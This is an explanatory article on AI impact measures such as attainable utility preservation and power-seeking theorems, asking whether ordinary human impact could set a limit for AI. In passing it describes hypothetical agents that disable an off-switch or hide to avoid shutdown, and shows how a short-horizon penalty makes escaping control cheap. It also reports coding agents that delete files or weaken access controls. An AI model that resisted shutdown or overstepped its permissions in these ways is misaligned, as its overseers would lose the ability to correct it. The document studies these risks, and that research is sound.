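# Human behaviour as a baseline for judging the impact of AI actions on goal achievement

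## How an action's effect on the ability to reach goals is measured

An impact measure scores how much an AI system's actions change the world, or change what anyone can still do in it. AI safety researchers proposed such measures as a precaution, because designers cannot list everything an AI should leave alone but can penalise it for large changes of any kind. Some of the leading measures score changes in the ability to achieve goals. People constantly change their own and each other's ability to achieve goals, for example when they spend savings, build on a field or take the last seat on a train. Ordinary human behaviour therefore seems a natural baseline for how much change to allow an AI. Whether it would work as one depends partly on how much impact people have, which nobody can determine without first defining "impact".

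### Damage that nobody thought to forbid

Designers usually express the goal of an AI agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) as a score. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where much of this work began, a reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and the agent learns to make the total over time as large as it can. Problems come from what the reward function leaves out. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that must get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. The reward function includes nothing about the vase, so the agent scores highest by taking that path and breaking it.

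Correcting an AI's goal after it has acted may be too late to prevent lasting damage. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a robotic factory assistant that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. The designers can fix the function at once, but the equipment stays broken, and every product that needed it becomes harder to make.

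Agents built on language models now make errors of this sort in everyday software. In the benchmark of *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 leading models worked through 201 office tasks and caused side effects the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. The rate was still 12.8% among runs that reached the user's goal, so reaching the goal is weak evidence that an agent avoided side effects. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for a coding agent that completes a harmless request but also does harm, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Agents can do such harm without malice. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) traces overreach to vague instructions, which leave the agent to decide what to act on and how far to go. Vague instructions are not the only cause, since tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* that had clear instructions but a trap in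 their structure still produced side effects 8.4% of the time.

The makers of that benchmark could count the errors because they had spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch. An impact penalty is an attempt to do without such a list. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) sets out the general form:

U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, R is a penalty for having a large impact, and μ is a number that sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task score. Only the task score has an upper limit, because otherwise an agent could accept any amount of impact in return for enough success at its task.

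### From physical change to ability

It is difficult to say what R should measure. Counting physical changes fails because every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, and hardly any of the rearrangements matter. Counting only changes to large objects also fails. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) retell a thought experiment in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human is trivial compared with that shift.

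Alexander Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), instead measures what the agent could still achieve. A goal is anything that a reward function can score. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, so a human policy describes how a person or group behaves. The attainable utility of a goal is how well an agent could achieve it from the present situation if it tried. Attainable utility differs from utility roughly as the money someone could earn this year differs from the money in their bank account.

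Turner and colleagues observe that the abilities to reach different goals are linked. Someone who spends an hour reading their paper can't spend it learning woodworking, and someone out hiking can't reach the airport as quickly. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean factory floor. They hypothesize that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals will usually keep its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody has managed to specify it. The designer therefore picks a set of auxiliary goals, which can be randomly generated, and subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward whenever an action changes how well the agent could achieve them.

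Change has to be change from something, which is the job of the comparison policy. In AUP this is usually doing nothing. For an agent in situation s that is considering action a, with n auxiliary goals, the penalty is

Impact(s, a) = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of goal i after the agent takes action a, meaning how well the agent could do at that goal if it acted optimally from then on. For each goal, the formula takes the absolute difference between the attainable utility after acting and after doing nothing, then averages these differences across goals. Krakovna and colleagues also write the measure as an average. *Conservative Agency* instead sums the differences and divides by the agent's total attainable utility after doing nothing, so that the arbitrary units of the reward functions do not matter.

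AUP ignores the sign of a change in ability, so it penalises gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues defend this choice with the case of an agent that is about to be shut down for correction. The agent would lose all its abilities if it did nothing, but it could keep them by hiding in the factory, which counts as a gain relative to doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not penalise hiding, while a penalty on changes in either direction would penalise it heavily. As a result, "impact" in the AUP sense covers benefits as well as damage, and a large score does not mean that anything bad has happened.

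Two related measures are common in the same literature. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of its environment, compared with a reference state. It does not count gains. Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's choice of actions could determine what it later observes.

"Power" is the closest everyday word for the ability to reach goals. On the podcast AXRP, Turner told the host, Daniel Filan, that he takes power to be the ability to achieve a range of different things, and noted that the French *pouvoir* is both the noun "power" and the verb "to be able". Researchers often formalise power as average attainable utility over a distribution of goals. An action can have a sizeable impact without changing power. If it makes one goal much easier and another equally harder, average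 ability stays the same, but the impact formula takes the absolute value of each change before averaging, so the changes do not cancel out.

### A carpenter's chair

For example, a carpenter has 10 planks. The four auxiliary goals are a table, which needs 6 planks; shelves, which need 4; a boat, which needs 10; and a timber stock, which scores the number of planks divided by 10, up to a maximum of 1. Each of the three building goals scores 1 if the carpenter has enough planks and 0 otherwise. Each goal is scored as if all the planks were available for it, because attainable utility concerns what the carpenter could do if that goal were the only one. The carpenter considers making a chair, which would use 2 planks.

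| Auxiliary goal | Attainable utility after doing nothing (10 planks) | Attainable utility after making the chair (8 planks) | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table (6 planks) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shelves (4 planks) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat (10 planks) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Timber stock (planks/10) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mean | | | 0.30 |

Almost all of the 0.30 comes from no longer being able to build the boat. A second chair, made from the remaining 8 planks, would have an impact of only 0.05, because the boat is already impossible and the table is still possible. So the impact of making a chair depends on how close the carpenter's stock is to the minimum that some goal requires.

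A working day is a long run of actions, and any claim about human behaviour is a claim about policies. The same idea extends to a policy π that an agent follows for T steps:

Impact(s, π, T) = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Vᵢ(after T steps of π) − Vᵢ(after T steps of doing nothing)|

Vᵢ is the expected attainable utility of goal i in the situation the agent has reached by then. If the carpenter makes a chair a day for five days, the planks run out, Vᵢ falls from 1 to 0 for all four goals, and the impact of the five-day policy is 1.0. One could also score each chair separately by comparing the day spent making it with an idle day that starts with the same planks. These scores are 0.30, 0.05, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.05, which also add up to 1.0.

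The two ways of adding up impact give different totals once the carpenter undoes something. Suppose he lends out 2 planks on Monday and takes them back on Tuesday. His impact over the two days together is zero, but his daily scores add up to 0.60. Naiff and Goel note that scoring a whole policy over a window rewards an agent for reversing its effects before the window closes, and misses any effect that arrives later. They do not regard all such reversals as faults. For example, a robot that opens the door to go out for groceries ought to shut it again. Much of what people do is temporary in this way (borrowing, parking, occupying a room), so the choice of method could change a human total considerably.

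### Two meanings of "baseline"

In the technical literature on side effects, a baseline is what an action is compared with. Krakovna and colleagues split every side-effect penalty into a baseline state and a measure of how far the present state deviates from it. In ordinary speech, a baseline is often a level to match or stay under, as when a hospital uses last year's infection rate. A proposal to use a "human baseline" could therefore mean comparing an AI's actions with what a person would have done in its place, or letting the AI have as much impact as a person has. "Comparison policy" is a clearer term for the first and "impact limit" for the second. In the carpenter example, the idle day is the comparison policy, and 0.30 could be the impact limit.

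*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) combines two meanings of "baseline". It defines "baseline value" as the value, judged by human preferences, of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, which is the familiar do-nothing comparison. It also uses this value as a threshold below which an agent's results count as harm. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the threshold without causing a catastrophe, so the paper adds a second, much lower reference point for judging how bad the harm is. Baseline value depends on human preferences, whereas AUP's impact measure does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so a result in one framework does not carry over to the other.

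In their account, an AI's impact is measured against a world where the AI does nothing but people go on working, building and improving things. An AI that scores zero on this comparison leaves human activity as it would have been, however large that activity's own impact is. Measuring a person's impact means comparing with a world where that person does nothing while everyone else carries on.

The limit can be a hard cap or a weight on the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a weight, because a strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would prevent an agent from ever breaking an egg to make an omelette. With a suitable weight, the agent would break the eggs because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but it would not walk through a vase to save a few seconds. The agent's behaviour then depends on how the weight is set. Naiff and Goel describe the obvious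 method, which is to begin with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does its job. This works if there is a wide range of settings between useless and dangerous, and if the designers can tell when they have left that range. Naiff and Goel doubt that either condition can be taken for granted. A figure drawn from human behaviour is attractive largely because it would come from outside this process. One proposal similarly uses the making of a single paperclip as its unit of impact.

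### Five choices behind any human figure

Data alone cannot show whether people have a large impact. Someone must first decide what to compare people with, over what period, whether ability means the best possible performance or a realistic one, whose ability counts, and which goals to include.

Choosing a baseline is already difficult when the agent is a machine. An agent that compares the present with its starting state has a reason to prevent any change, including changes that other people want. In one of the test environments of Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, and such an agent takes the dish off the belt. An agent that compares the present with a world in which it had never acted may rescue a vase from the belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without it. Turner and colleagues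 therefore restart the comparison at each step, comparing what would follow from acting in the current state with what would follow from not acting.

That fix also has a problem, because doing nothing can itself have large effects. Filan described an agent that opens a door on a windy day to leave the house. Once the door is open, "doing nothing" means letting the wind wreck the room, so closing the door counts as an impact. Naiff and Goel mention a self-driving car about to enter a bend, for which doing nothing means a crash. Such situations are common in human work. For example, a surgeon who stops halfway through an operation has a large effect on the patient. Turner conceded on AXRP that some environments have no idle action, and suggested that a good one would keep the important options open, though he did not think this was the full story.

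People also have no starting point as convenient as the moment someone switches on an AI. A teacher's impact includes everything her pupils have learned from her if the comparison runs from the start of her career, but only that day's lessons if it restarts every morning. Comparing people with their own normal behaviour would avoid the need to imagine an idle human, but it would give very different results. A carpenter who normally makes a chair every day would have an impact of zero for making one and 0.30 for taking the day off.

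The measurement period matters because effects arrive late and fade. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on. In their experiments, each step counts for 0.996 times as much as the one before. At that rate, disabling the switch now gives an attainable utility of 250, while doing nothing now gives 249 because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is 1, so the penalty for escaping human control is negligible. Their remedy is to imagine the agent idle for many steps after each option and compare the results at the end. The agent is still running if it disabled the switch and off if it did nothing, so the penalty is large.

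An action's impact can also disappear over time. Suppose the carpenter makes a chair on Monday and a merchant delivers 2 planks to him on Friday. The chair has an impact of 0.30 on Monday evening but none by the weekend, because he then has 10 planks instead of the 12 he would have had without making it, and all four goals are fully attainable with either number. Measuring people's impact by the day and by the month could therefore give quite different totals, both of them correct.

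The Q-values in AUP describe how well the agent could do if it made no mistakes from now on. Real people fall well short of that ideal, and by differing amounts. A carpenter who has never learned to build boats loses nothing when the boat goes out of reach, so for him the impact of the chair is 0.05. Ideal ability can also look strange when several people have it at once, as Turner's discussion of chess on AXRP shows. If two players are bad, each could win for certain by playing perfectly against the other's actual moves, so both have the power to win the same game. As both improve, their combined power falls, even though neither has lost a piece or forgotten the rules.

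In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) take the realistic approach, using a form of empowerment that depends on how people actually behave. It measures how much an observer can learn about the state some steps later from a person's actions, when those actions are drawn from the person's own policy. They compute this with an AI assistant present, and again with a reference assistant, for instance one that acts at random. This method detects losses that measures of ideal access miss. A person may still end up in a certain state, but only because someone else brings it about, and so have lost influence without losing access. However, the method measures influence over states rather than success at goals, and the result changes if the person's habits change.

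The most consequential choice is whose ability to measure. AUP measures the agent's own. Naiff and Goel call such measures "indexical", and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise notes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. Filan objected to Turner that if a robot breaks someone's vase, the owner is bothered because they can no longer put it on their table, and the robot's loss of vase-related options seems irrelevant. Turner replied that the robot's ability is easier to specify, because its designers know what actions it can take, whereas he knew of no good way to list a human's. As a partial defence, he added that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how badly things can go for them.

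That defence depends on the robot being under its owner's control, and it does little for third parties. Yang and colleagues simulated an assistant that learns to increase one user's empowerment in a small grid of squares, boxes and walls, which the user shares with a bystander. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The bystanders were simple programs in a deliberately cramped world, so we can infer little from the percentages about offices or streets. But the mechanism is familiar, as in the paper's example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking the scarce meeting rooms for its manager.

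For an AI, there is at least an argument that its own ability can stand in for its owner's. No such argument applies to people, who do not exist to carry out their neighbours' corrected instructions. Give the carpenter a neighbour who also has 10 planks and the same four goals. The chair changes the carpenter's mean ability by 0.30 and the neighbour's by 0. Now suppose that the carpenter steals the neighbour's planks. He has 20, but he could already build the table, the shelves or the boat, and his timber stock was already at its maximum of 1. His own mean ability changes by 0. The neighbour's falls by 1.0, the largest change possible. (The example leaves out the police, who might reduce the carpenter's options considerably.)

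The theft's score of zero depends on the list of goals, so a better list might correct it. Filan asked Turner how the designers of an AUP agent should choose the list, since goals about the position of every molecule in the air would count changes that nobody cares about. Turner answered that the auxiliary goals should be written in the same terms as the agent's main task, which for most tasks means everyday objects. The carpenter's goals already are. A fifth goal of the same kind could be to build two boats, which needs 20 planks. The carpenter could not do this before making the chair and still cannot afterwards, so the chair's score drops from 0.30 to 0.24 only because the average now covers five goals. The theft makes two boats possible, so its score rises from 0 to 0.20.

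With the longer list of goals, the theft scores above zero but still below the chair. Dividing by total attainable utility, as Turner and colleagues do, keeps that order, with 0.30 for the chair and 0.25 for the theft. Counting only losses, as relative reachability does, returns the theft's score to zero. Suppose a designer watches an honest carpenter make a chair, scores the effect on the carpenter's own ability to reach goals, and sets an AI's impact limit at that score. The limit would allow the theft under either list of goals. If the designer instead measures the effect on the neighbour's ability to reach the same five goals, the chair scores 0 and the theft 0.80.

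## Theoretical arguments about the size of ordinary human impact

The carpenter's scores depend on which goals are on the list. There are several theoretical arguments that, for almost any list, people can't do anything useful without changing what they or others can achieve. Nearly all of these arguments concern AI agents, but their premises also hold for people: time is limited, some resources help with many things, and small causes can have large effects. If the arguments show that ordinary behaviour has a large impact, a limit on AI impact based on that behaviour would be loose.

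### A theorem about effects on other goals

In 2018 Turner proved that if an action changes how well an agent could achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal. He called this result "no free attainable utility". It covers every goal that a computer program could score. A goal here assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a sequence of the agent's actions and observations, and assigns 0 to the blank record that follows a shutdown.

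The proof starts with the case where the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can choose its later actions freely whether or not it takes this one, so the improvement must come from what it expects to observe. Some observation that scores highly for its goal has become more likely. That observation also scores highly for other goals, and at least one of them has become easier to achieve too. The same reasoning covers actions that damage the agent's prospects. So if doing nothing is not already the best plan for a goal, every best plan for it changes the agent's ability to reach some other goal.

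The theorem rules out an impact of exactly zero but allows an impact of a billionth. The other goal can be a near copy of the first. Halving every score in the agent's own goal gives a different goal whose attainable utility changes whenever the original's does. Turner's 2018 penalty also gives less weight to goals that take longer programs to compute, halving the weight for each extra bit. A goal whose program is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth of the weight, so the one goal whose attainable utility must change may hardly affect the total.

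Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that we can learn much about impact from the theorem. He took it to mean that the penalty pushes agents towards inaction, and thought it "decidedly trivial" if goals can score an agent's whole history. He also showed that it fails for some lists of goals, even infinite ones. In his example, an agent wants to stand in a certain spot, and each auxiliary goal is a differently weighted count of intact vases and flowerpots. If these are all broken beyond repair, every auxiliary goal stays at 0 whatever the agent does, so it incurs no penalty. Turner agreed that the proof needs the full set of computable goals, but suspected, on informal grounds, that the result holds for many short lists in the real world because most goals draw on the same general abilities.

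The theorem also doesn't cover many single steps, because they don't change the agent's ability to reach its own goal. If the carpenter wants a chair by Friday, he can have one whether he makes it on Monday or Tuesday. The theorem does apply when we compare his whole plan with doing nothing all week, but Turner acknowledged that it doesn't always cover unfinished plans.

Another of Turner's results is that dividing a plan into finer actions and penalising each one can raise the total penalty or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. Suppose one researcher describes a nurse's shift as eight tasks and another splits those tasks into 10,000 movements. The second researcher's total for the same shift will be at least as large. A large total for a human day may therefore reflect how finely someone divided the day.

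### Giving things up and gaining ability

Turner distinguishes between actions that change attainable utility by using up time or materials that other goals need and actions that change it by making many goals easier at once, as learning, earning and building do. AUP penalises both effects. An apprentice who gives up her evenings to learn a trade seems to have a large impact in both ways, because she uses up time and gains a skill that helps with many goals.

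One of Turner's readers asked how AUP would treat learning, giving the example of an AI that is tasked with inventing a better solar cell and begins by reading a materials science textbook. The reader asked whether this would count as gaining forbidden power, since the book would help with many other projects. Turner replied that it depends on how much power the AI would gain from reading compared with other plans. AUP penalises gaining power but does not ban it, so the AI could read the book if the task were worth the penalty, and would avoid plans that bring power the task doesn't need. Turner had also argued that improving a method for one job changes the ability to reach most goals far less than developing a method that works for almost any job. Human learning varies in the same way, from memorising a door code to learning to read.

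The definition of attainable utility is another reason to expect reading the textbook to have a low impact score. An agent that does nothing today can read the book tomorrow, so the impact of reading it now is at most the utility lost by waiting. With the discount of 0.996 per step from the *Conservative Agency* experiments and goals that score between 0 and 1, a book that takes one step to read can raise attainable utility by at most 0.004. Longer projects can have more impact. If a step is a day, a year of study could raise attainable utility by up to 0.77 (1 − 0.996³⁶⁵) compared with a year of idleness, even if the agent could still take the course after the idle year.

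Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a similar bound for actions that an agent can undo. Suppose the agent can move between two situations in one step each way, with certainty. Its power in the two situations then differs by at most

(c − b) × (1 − γ)

where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards and γ is the discount factor, 0.996 in the example above. The bound holds for each goal taken alone as well as for the average, so it also limits AUP's measure of impact, in which gains and losses don't cancel. Moving a chair across a room or parking a car in an empty street would again score no more than 0.004. The bound does not cover cutting up a plank or missing the last train. For an agent that always acts optimally and cares about the distant future, most of the impact of ordinary life would come from acts it can't undo and chances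 that won't return.

Real people do not act optimally, and someone who skips a course this year may never take it. If we measure ability by what people would realistically do, the impact of the course is closer to the whole difference that the qualification makes. This measure therefore makes the impact of learning look large, although it made the impact of the carpenter's chair look small when he had never learned to build boats.

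A second reader predicted that an AUP agent would make very few paperclips, because people make paperclips in factories and factories change what everyone can achieve. Turner asked whether a few paperclip factories really have a large impact in real life and, if not, why an ideal AUP agent would expect them to. Neither side offered a measurement, and both could be right, depending on whose abilities are averaged. If a factory changes the average ability of 10,000 townspeople by 0.1, its impact is 0.1 averaged over the town but about a ten-millionth averaged over 8 billion people.

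The same reader worried that a great new solar cell design would make its owner richer and more powerful at other people's expense, so AUP might rule out competence wherever one party's gain is another's loss. Turner answered that AUP does not directly penalise gains for the user, because it measures the agent's own ability. Shah had raised the opposite problem, that an AI penalised for changing what humans can achieve would never help them do anything. His objection applies to human work too. Teachers, doctors and locksmiths earn their living by changing what other people can do, so their work will count as high-impact under a measure that covers other people's ability, even though people generally regard it as harmless. Most of that impact will not count under a measure of the worker's own ability.

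### Butterfly effects

A further argument implies that every action has an enormous impact. Victoria Krakovna, lead author of the relative reachability paper, points out that taking a different route to work may change who is born. In Naiff and Goel's smaller example, lifting a finger disturbs the air and eventually alters the weather, which delays a conception by a few seconds, so the child has different genes. Filan describes how a computer could have similar effects. Its heat moves the air, and people wait for a program to finish or take another road because software has redirected the traffic. They then meet different people and have different children. Krakovna concludes that, taken literally, the argument means no action is low-impact. A limit set at the human level would then be useless, because even lifting a finger would have an enormous impact.

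Krakovna replies that options can remain open even when particular outcomes are lost. A commuter who takes a different route to work can't bring back the exact future that would have followed from the usual one, but can still earn a living, cook dinner or learn Spanish, much as before. In Krakovna's example, one auxiliary goal rewards the presence of vases. Breaking a vase makes that goal harder to achieve, so the measure can detect the broken vase even though the two futures differ in every detail anyway.

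This reply works best when we measure the ability of someone who exists in both futures. Across generations, the two futures contain different people, so we can't compare the abilities of a child who is conceived in only one of them. Averaging over whoever is alive avoids this problem, because replacing one unknown child with another does not change the expected average.

A second reply is to count only the effects that someone could predict. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, they vote for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the breakfast should still count as low impact, since many minor events could have swung such an election. Krakovna notes that people already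 judge responsibility this way. They blame a pedestrian who walks into a busy street and gets hit by a car, but not one hit by a falling brick.

Whether a formula follows this principle depends on the order of two operations. Suppose an action is equally likely to raise or lower someone's ability to reach a goal by 0.2. Taking the average first and the absolute value second gives

|½ × 0.2 + ½ × (−0.2)| = 0

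while taking the absolute value first and the average second gives

½ × |0.2| + ½ × |−0.2| = 0.2

AUP averages over possible outcomes before it takes the absolute value, because its attainable utilities are expected values. Effects that could go either way therefore cancel. Armstrong and Levinstein propose measures that average first and measures that average last. One of the first kind compares the probability of each possible future with the AI switched on and with it switched off. One of the second kind has the AI estimate how far those two probabilities would differ for an ideal forecaster, and averages the absolute differences. If an AI can predict that a trivial action will decide an election, but not in whose favour, the action can score close to zero on the first measure and high on the second.

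Armstrong and Levinstein motivate the second measure with a resident of 19th-century London who left no trace in any record. They argue that if nobody today could work out whether this person existed, the person probably had a very low impact. According to the butterfly argument, the same Londoner changed who is alive now. Both conclusions can be true, because the first is about what people can detect and the second is about what happened. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an ideal observer with complete data might always detect an agent's presence, however little it tried to change.

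Averaging gives protection only when the AI can't tell which way an effect will go. Such an AI scores the action above at 0. A better forecaster would know whether the change will be +0.2 or −0.2, and would score the action at 0.2 in either case. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein count an AI's poor forecasting as a help, because it keeps the probabilities with and without the AI close together. This help disappears as the AI's forecasts improve.

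A human reference level would depend on whose forecasts are used to measure impact. Suppose researchers measure a commuter's impact with human forecasts, get 0, and use that as the limit for an AI. An AI that drives the same route but forecasts its effects more accurately could exceed the limit even though it did only what the commuter did. To compare the two fairly, the researchers would have to use the same forecaster for both.

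However, using a weak forecaster for both creates another danger. People can't steer the world through butterfly effects, but Krakovna warned that a capable AI could cause them on purpose, and might do so if the penalty ignored them. She saw restricting the AI's model of its own effects as the easiest solution, though it would obviously make the AI less useful. Filan was more hopeful about inspecting an AI's internal workings to see whether it is deliberately trying to influence, say, which people are born. He acknowledged that this might require several philosophical advances, including a better understanding of what it means for a thought to refer to something.

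### Random goals and chosen goals

Krakovna was less concerned about butterfly effects than about measures that ignore human values. Such a measure may mostly track things nobody cares about, such as heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. She argued that if designers draw auxiliary goals at random, most of the goals will reward particular arrangements of air.

Such goals could make human impact look either tiny or huge. Suppose someone adds 996 goals about air molecules to the carpenter's original four. If making the chair doesn't affect his ability to reach any of the new goals, its impact falls from 0.30 to 0.0012. If instead every human movement changes each of the new attainable utilities by 0.5, making the chair scores 0.4992 and lifting a finger scores 0.498, so the measure barely distinguishes the two.

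Turner rejected this picture of AUP. The goals he used are scored on what the agent observes, so arrangements of molecules that it can't perceive don't affect the calculation. He also expected the same things to matter across random goals, because an agent needs much the same things to achieve nearly all of them, including energy, freedom to act and not being switched off. He suggested using a single auxiliary goal, which scores 1 as long as the agent is active. Krakovna accepted that her objection doesn't apply to this goal, because it isn't random. The human equivalent would be staying alive. By that standard a chair has almost no impact and crossing a busy road has a little, so nearly all of ordinary life would score close to zero.

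Krakovna pointed out that restricting goals to what an agent can perceive removes the air molecules, but may also remove things that matter to people and are hard to perceive, such as poisonous gas in a room. She preferred to choose goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about, and thought this would be easier than teaching an AI human values in full. Filan suspected that choosing these goals would take about as much human input as teaching the values themselves, in which case designers might as well teach the values and drop the impact measure. He called this "more of an impression than a belief".

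Even when the goals are well chosen, the measured impact depends on how they are combined. One measure in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* takes the largest expected change in any goal on a list covering nearly everything people might care about. Applied to the carpenter's four attainable utilities, that rule gives the chair an impact of 1.0, the highest possible, because making it puts the boat out of reach. Another measure in the same paper describes the world with millions or billions of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody could predict a change in any of these from one carpenter's chair, so its impact would be practically zero.

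### Power-seeking theorems

The arguments so far concern what an action does to ability. Power-seeking theorems concern which actions a capable agent would choose, and they might seem to show that people, as capable agents, must be accumulating ability all the time. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in situation s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

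Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything another region offers, and more. In their central results, Turner and colleagues prove that the larger region gives the agent at least as much power for most reward functions and, under certain conditions, that it is also the better choice for most of them. "Most" here means that, if we shuffle any set of rewards among the possible states in every way, at least as many shuffles favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. A shutdown usually leaves the agent in one state for good, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

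The paper gives an example in which rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can choose freely between two states, and stay in either, has a power of 2/3. For n states, the power is n/(n + 1). Closing one of two options therefore lowers the agent's power by about 0.17, while closing one of a hundred lowers it by about 0.0001. People's options are neither independent nor equally easy to reach, but the pattern is plausible. Buying the last loaf in a city hardly affects anyone's options if there are rolls, but buying it in a village with one shop and no rolls could affect them a good deal.

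The theorem about choices also requires that the states each action leads to cannot be reached any other way. Everyday decisions often do not meet this condition. For example, someone choosing between two flats can usually go for a walk first and then take either of them.

An optimal agent does not always choose the move that gives it more power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The move to the more powerful state is optimal with probability 1/3, and the other move with probability 2/3. Gaining power can be a detour, as when someone spends years qualifying for a job that gets them no closer to what they want.

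People do not act optimally, and Turner and colleagues left it to future work to extend their theory to the policies that agents actually learn. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), later results cover some sub-optimal policies and agents that learn goals of their own. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, who produced one of those results, speculated that changing an advanced AI's reward function might work like changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably reinforce different activities and so change the person's priorities. This conjecture about how goals form gives no estimate of how much power anyone actually gains.

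Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals. His proofs assume an agent that maximises expected utility, and he doubts the argument that every sufficiently sophisticated agent must behave like one. He also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, a job with more pay helps with some goals, while a job with more free time helps with others. Tarsney finds the theory more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Few people have that chance, so the theory is less informative about ordinary human behaviour.

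*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three easily confused claims: that power helps with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. The first does not establish the second, because agents have several goals at once and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Nor does the second establish the third. Most people want to be paid, but very few want to rule the world, partly because they find the prospect unappealing.

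Thorstad also argues that facts about most reward functions are "motivationally inert", meaning that we can infer little from them about how any particular agent will behave. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces someone who prefers robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways of assigning the values that favour a crime, but it does not make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

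The count also depends on how someone models the possible states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, even if the agent only counts sheep. Counting a person's options raises the same difficulty, because retirement could be one state or a thousand, depending on whether the list includes every possible hobby.

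*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the critique, objects to the psychology behind the theorems. It argues that reinforcement learning captures only part of human thought, which also involves symbolic reasoning and planning. It also argues that the theorems leave out moral motivation, which is a large part of why people take much less than they could use.

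Thorstad criticises the argument that AI will disempower humanity, using everyday examples as his evidence about people. These examples make it hard to infer from the theorems that people have a large impact, but they do not show that human impact is small, since Thorstad grants that people pursue money and other forms of power in moderation. People can also have a large impact without any interest in power. For example, a careless smoker who burns down a warehouse changes what many people, including the smoker, can achieve.

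### How the five choices change the answer

None of these arguments gives a figure for human impact, because the figure depends on five choices that anyone measuring it has to make. Suppose a driving instructor teaches 20 pupils for a term and all of them pass their test. Being able to drive raises each pupil's realistic ability to reach five of the ten goals on the list by 0.2 per goal. Compared with a term in which the instructor does nothing and the pupils have no lessons, the average impact per pupil is 0.10. The table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time.

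| Choice | Change to the measure | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison policy | Compare with a colleague giving the same lessons | 0 |
| Period | Measure a year later, when the pupils would have passed with someone else | 0 |
| Ideal or realistic ability | Assume ideal pupils, who would pass without lessons | 0 |
| Whose ability | Measure the instructor's own ability, leaving out her fees | 0 |
| Goals | Add 990 goals that driving does not affect | 0.001 |

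Other choices make the impact larger. If the list includes only the five goals that driving helps with, the impact doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. Adding up the pupils' changes instead of averaging them raises it from 0.10 to 2.0.

Two of the choices can either raise or lower the impact. Assuming ideal ability removes the impact of the driving lessons but raises that of the carpenter's chair. Considering a longer period lets some effects fade but gives others time to spread, such as the damage from a farmer draining a marsh.

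AUP's usual settings measure only changes in the agent's own ideal ability, so most routine human actions should score close to zero. The exceptions are actions that use up something scarce or permanently close off an option. The intuition that people constantly change one another's prospects is about other people's realistic ability, which is also what the 0.10 for the driving lessons measures. A designer who used that 0.10 as the limit on changes in an AUP agent's own ideal ability would allow far more change than the instructor caused in their own.

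## Experiments with simulated agents

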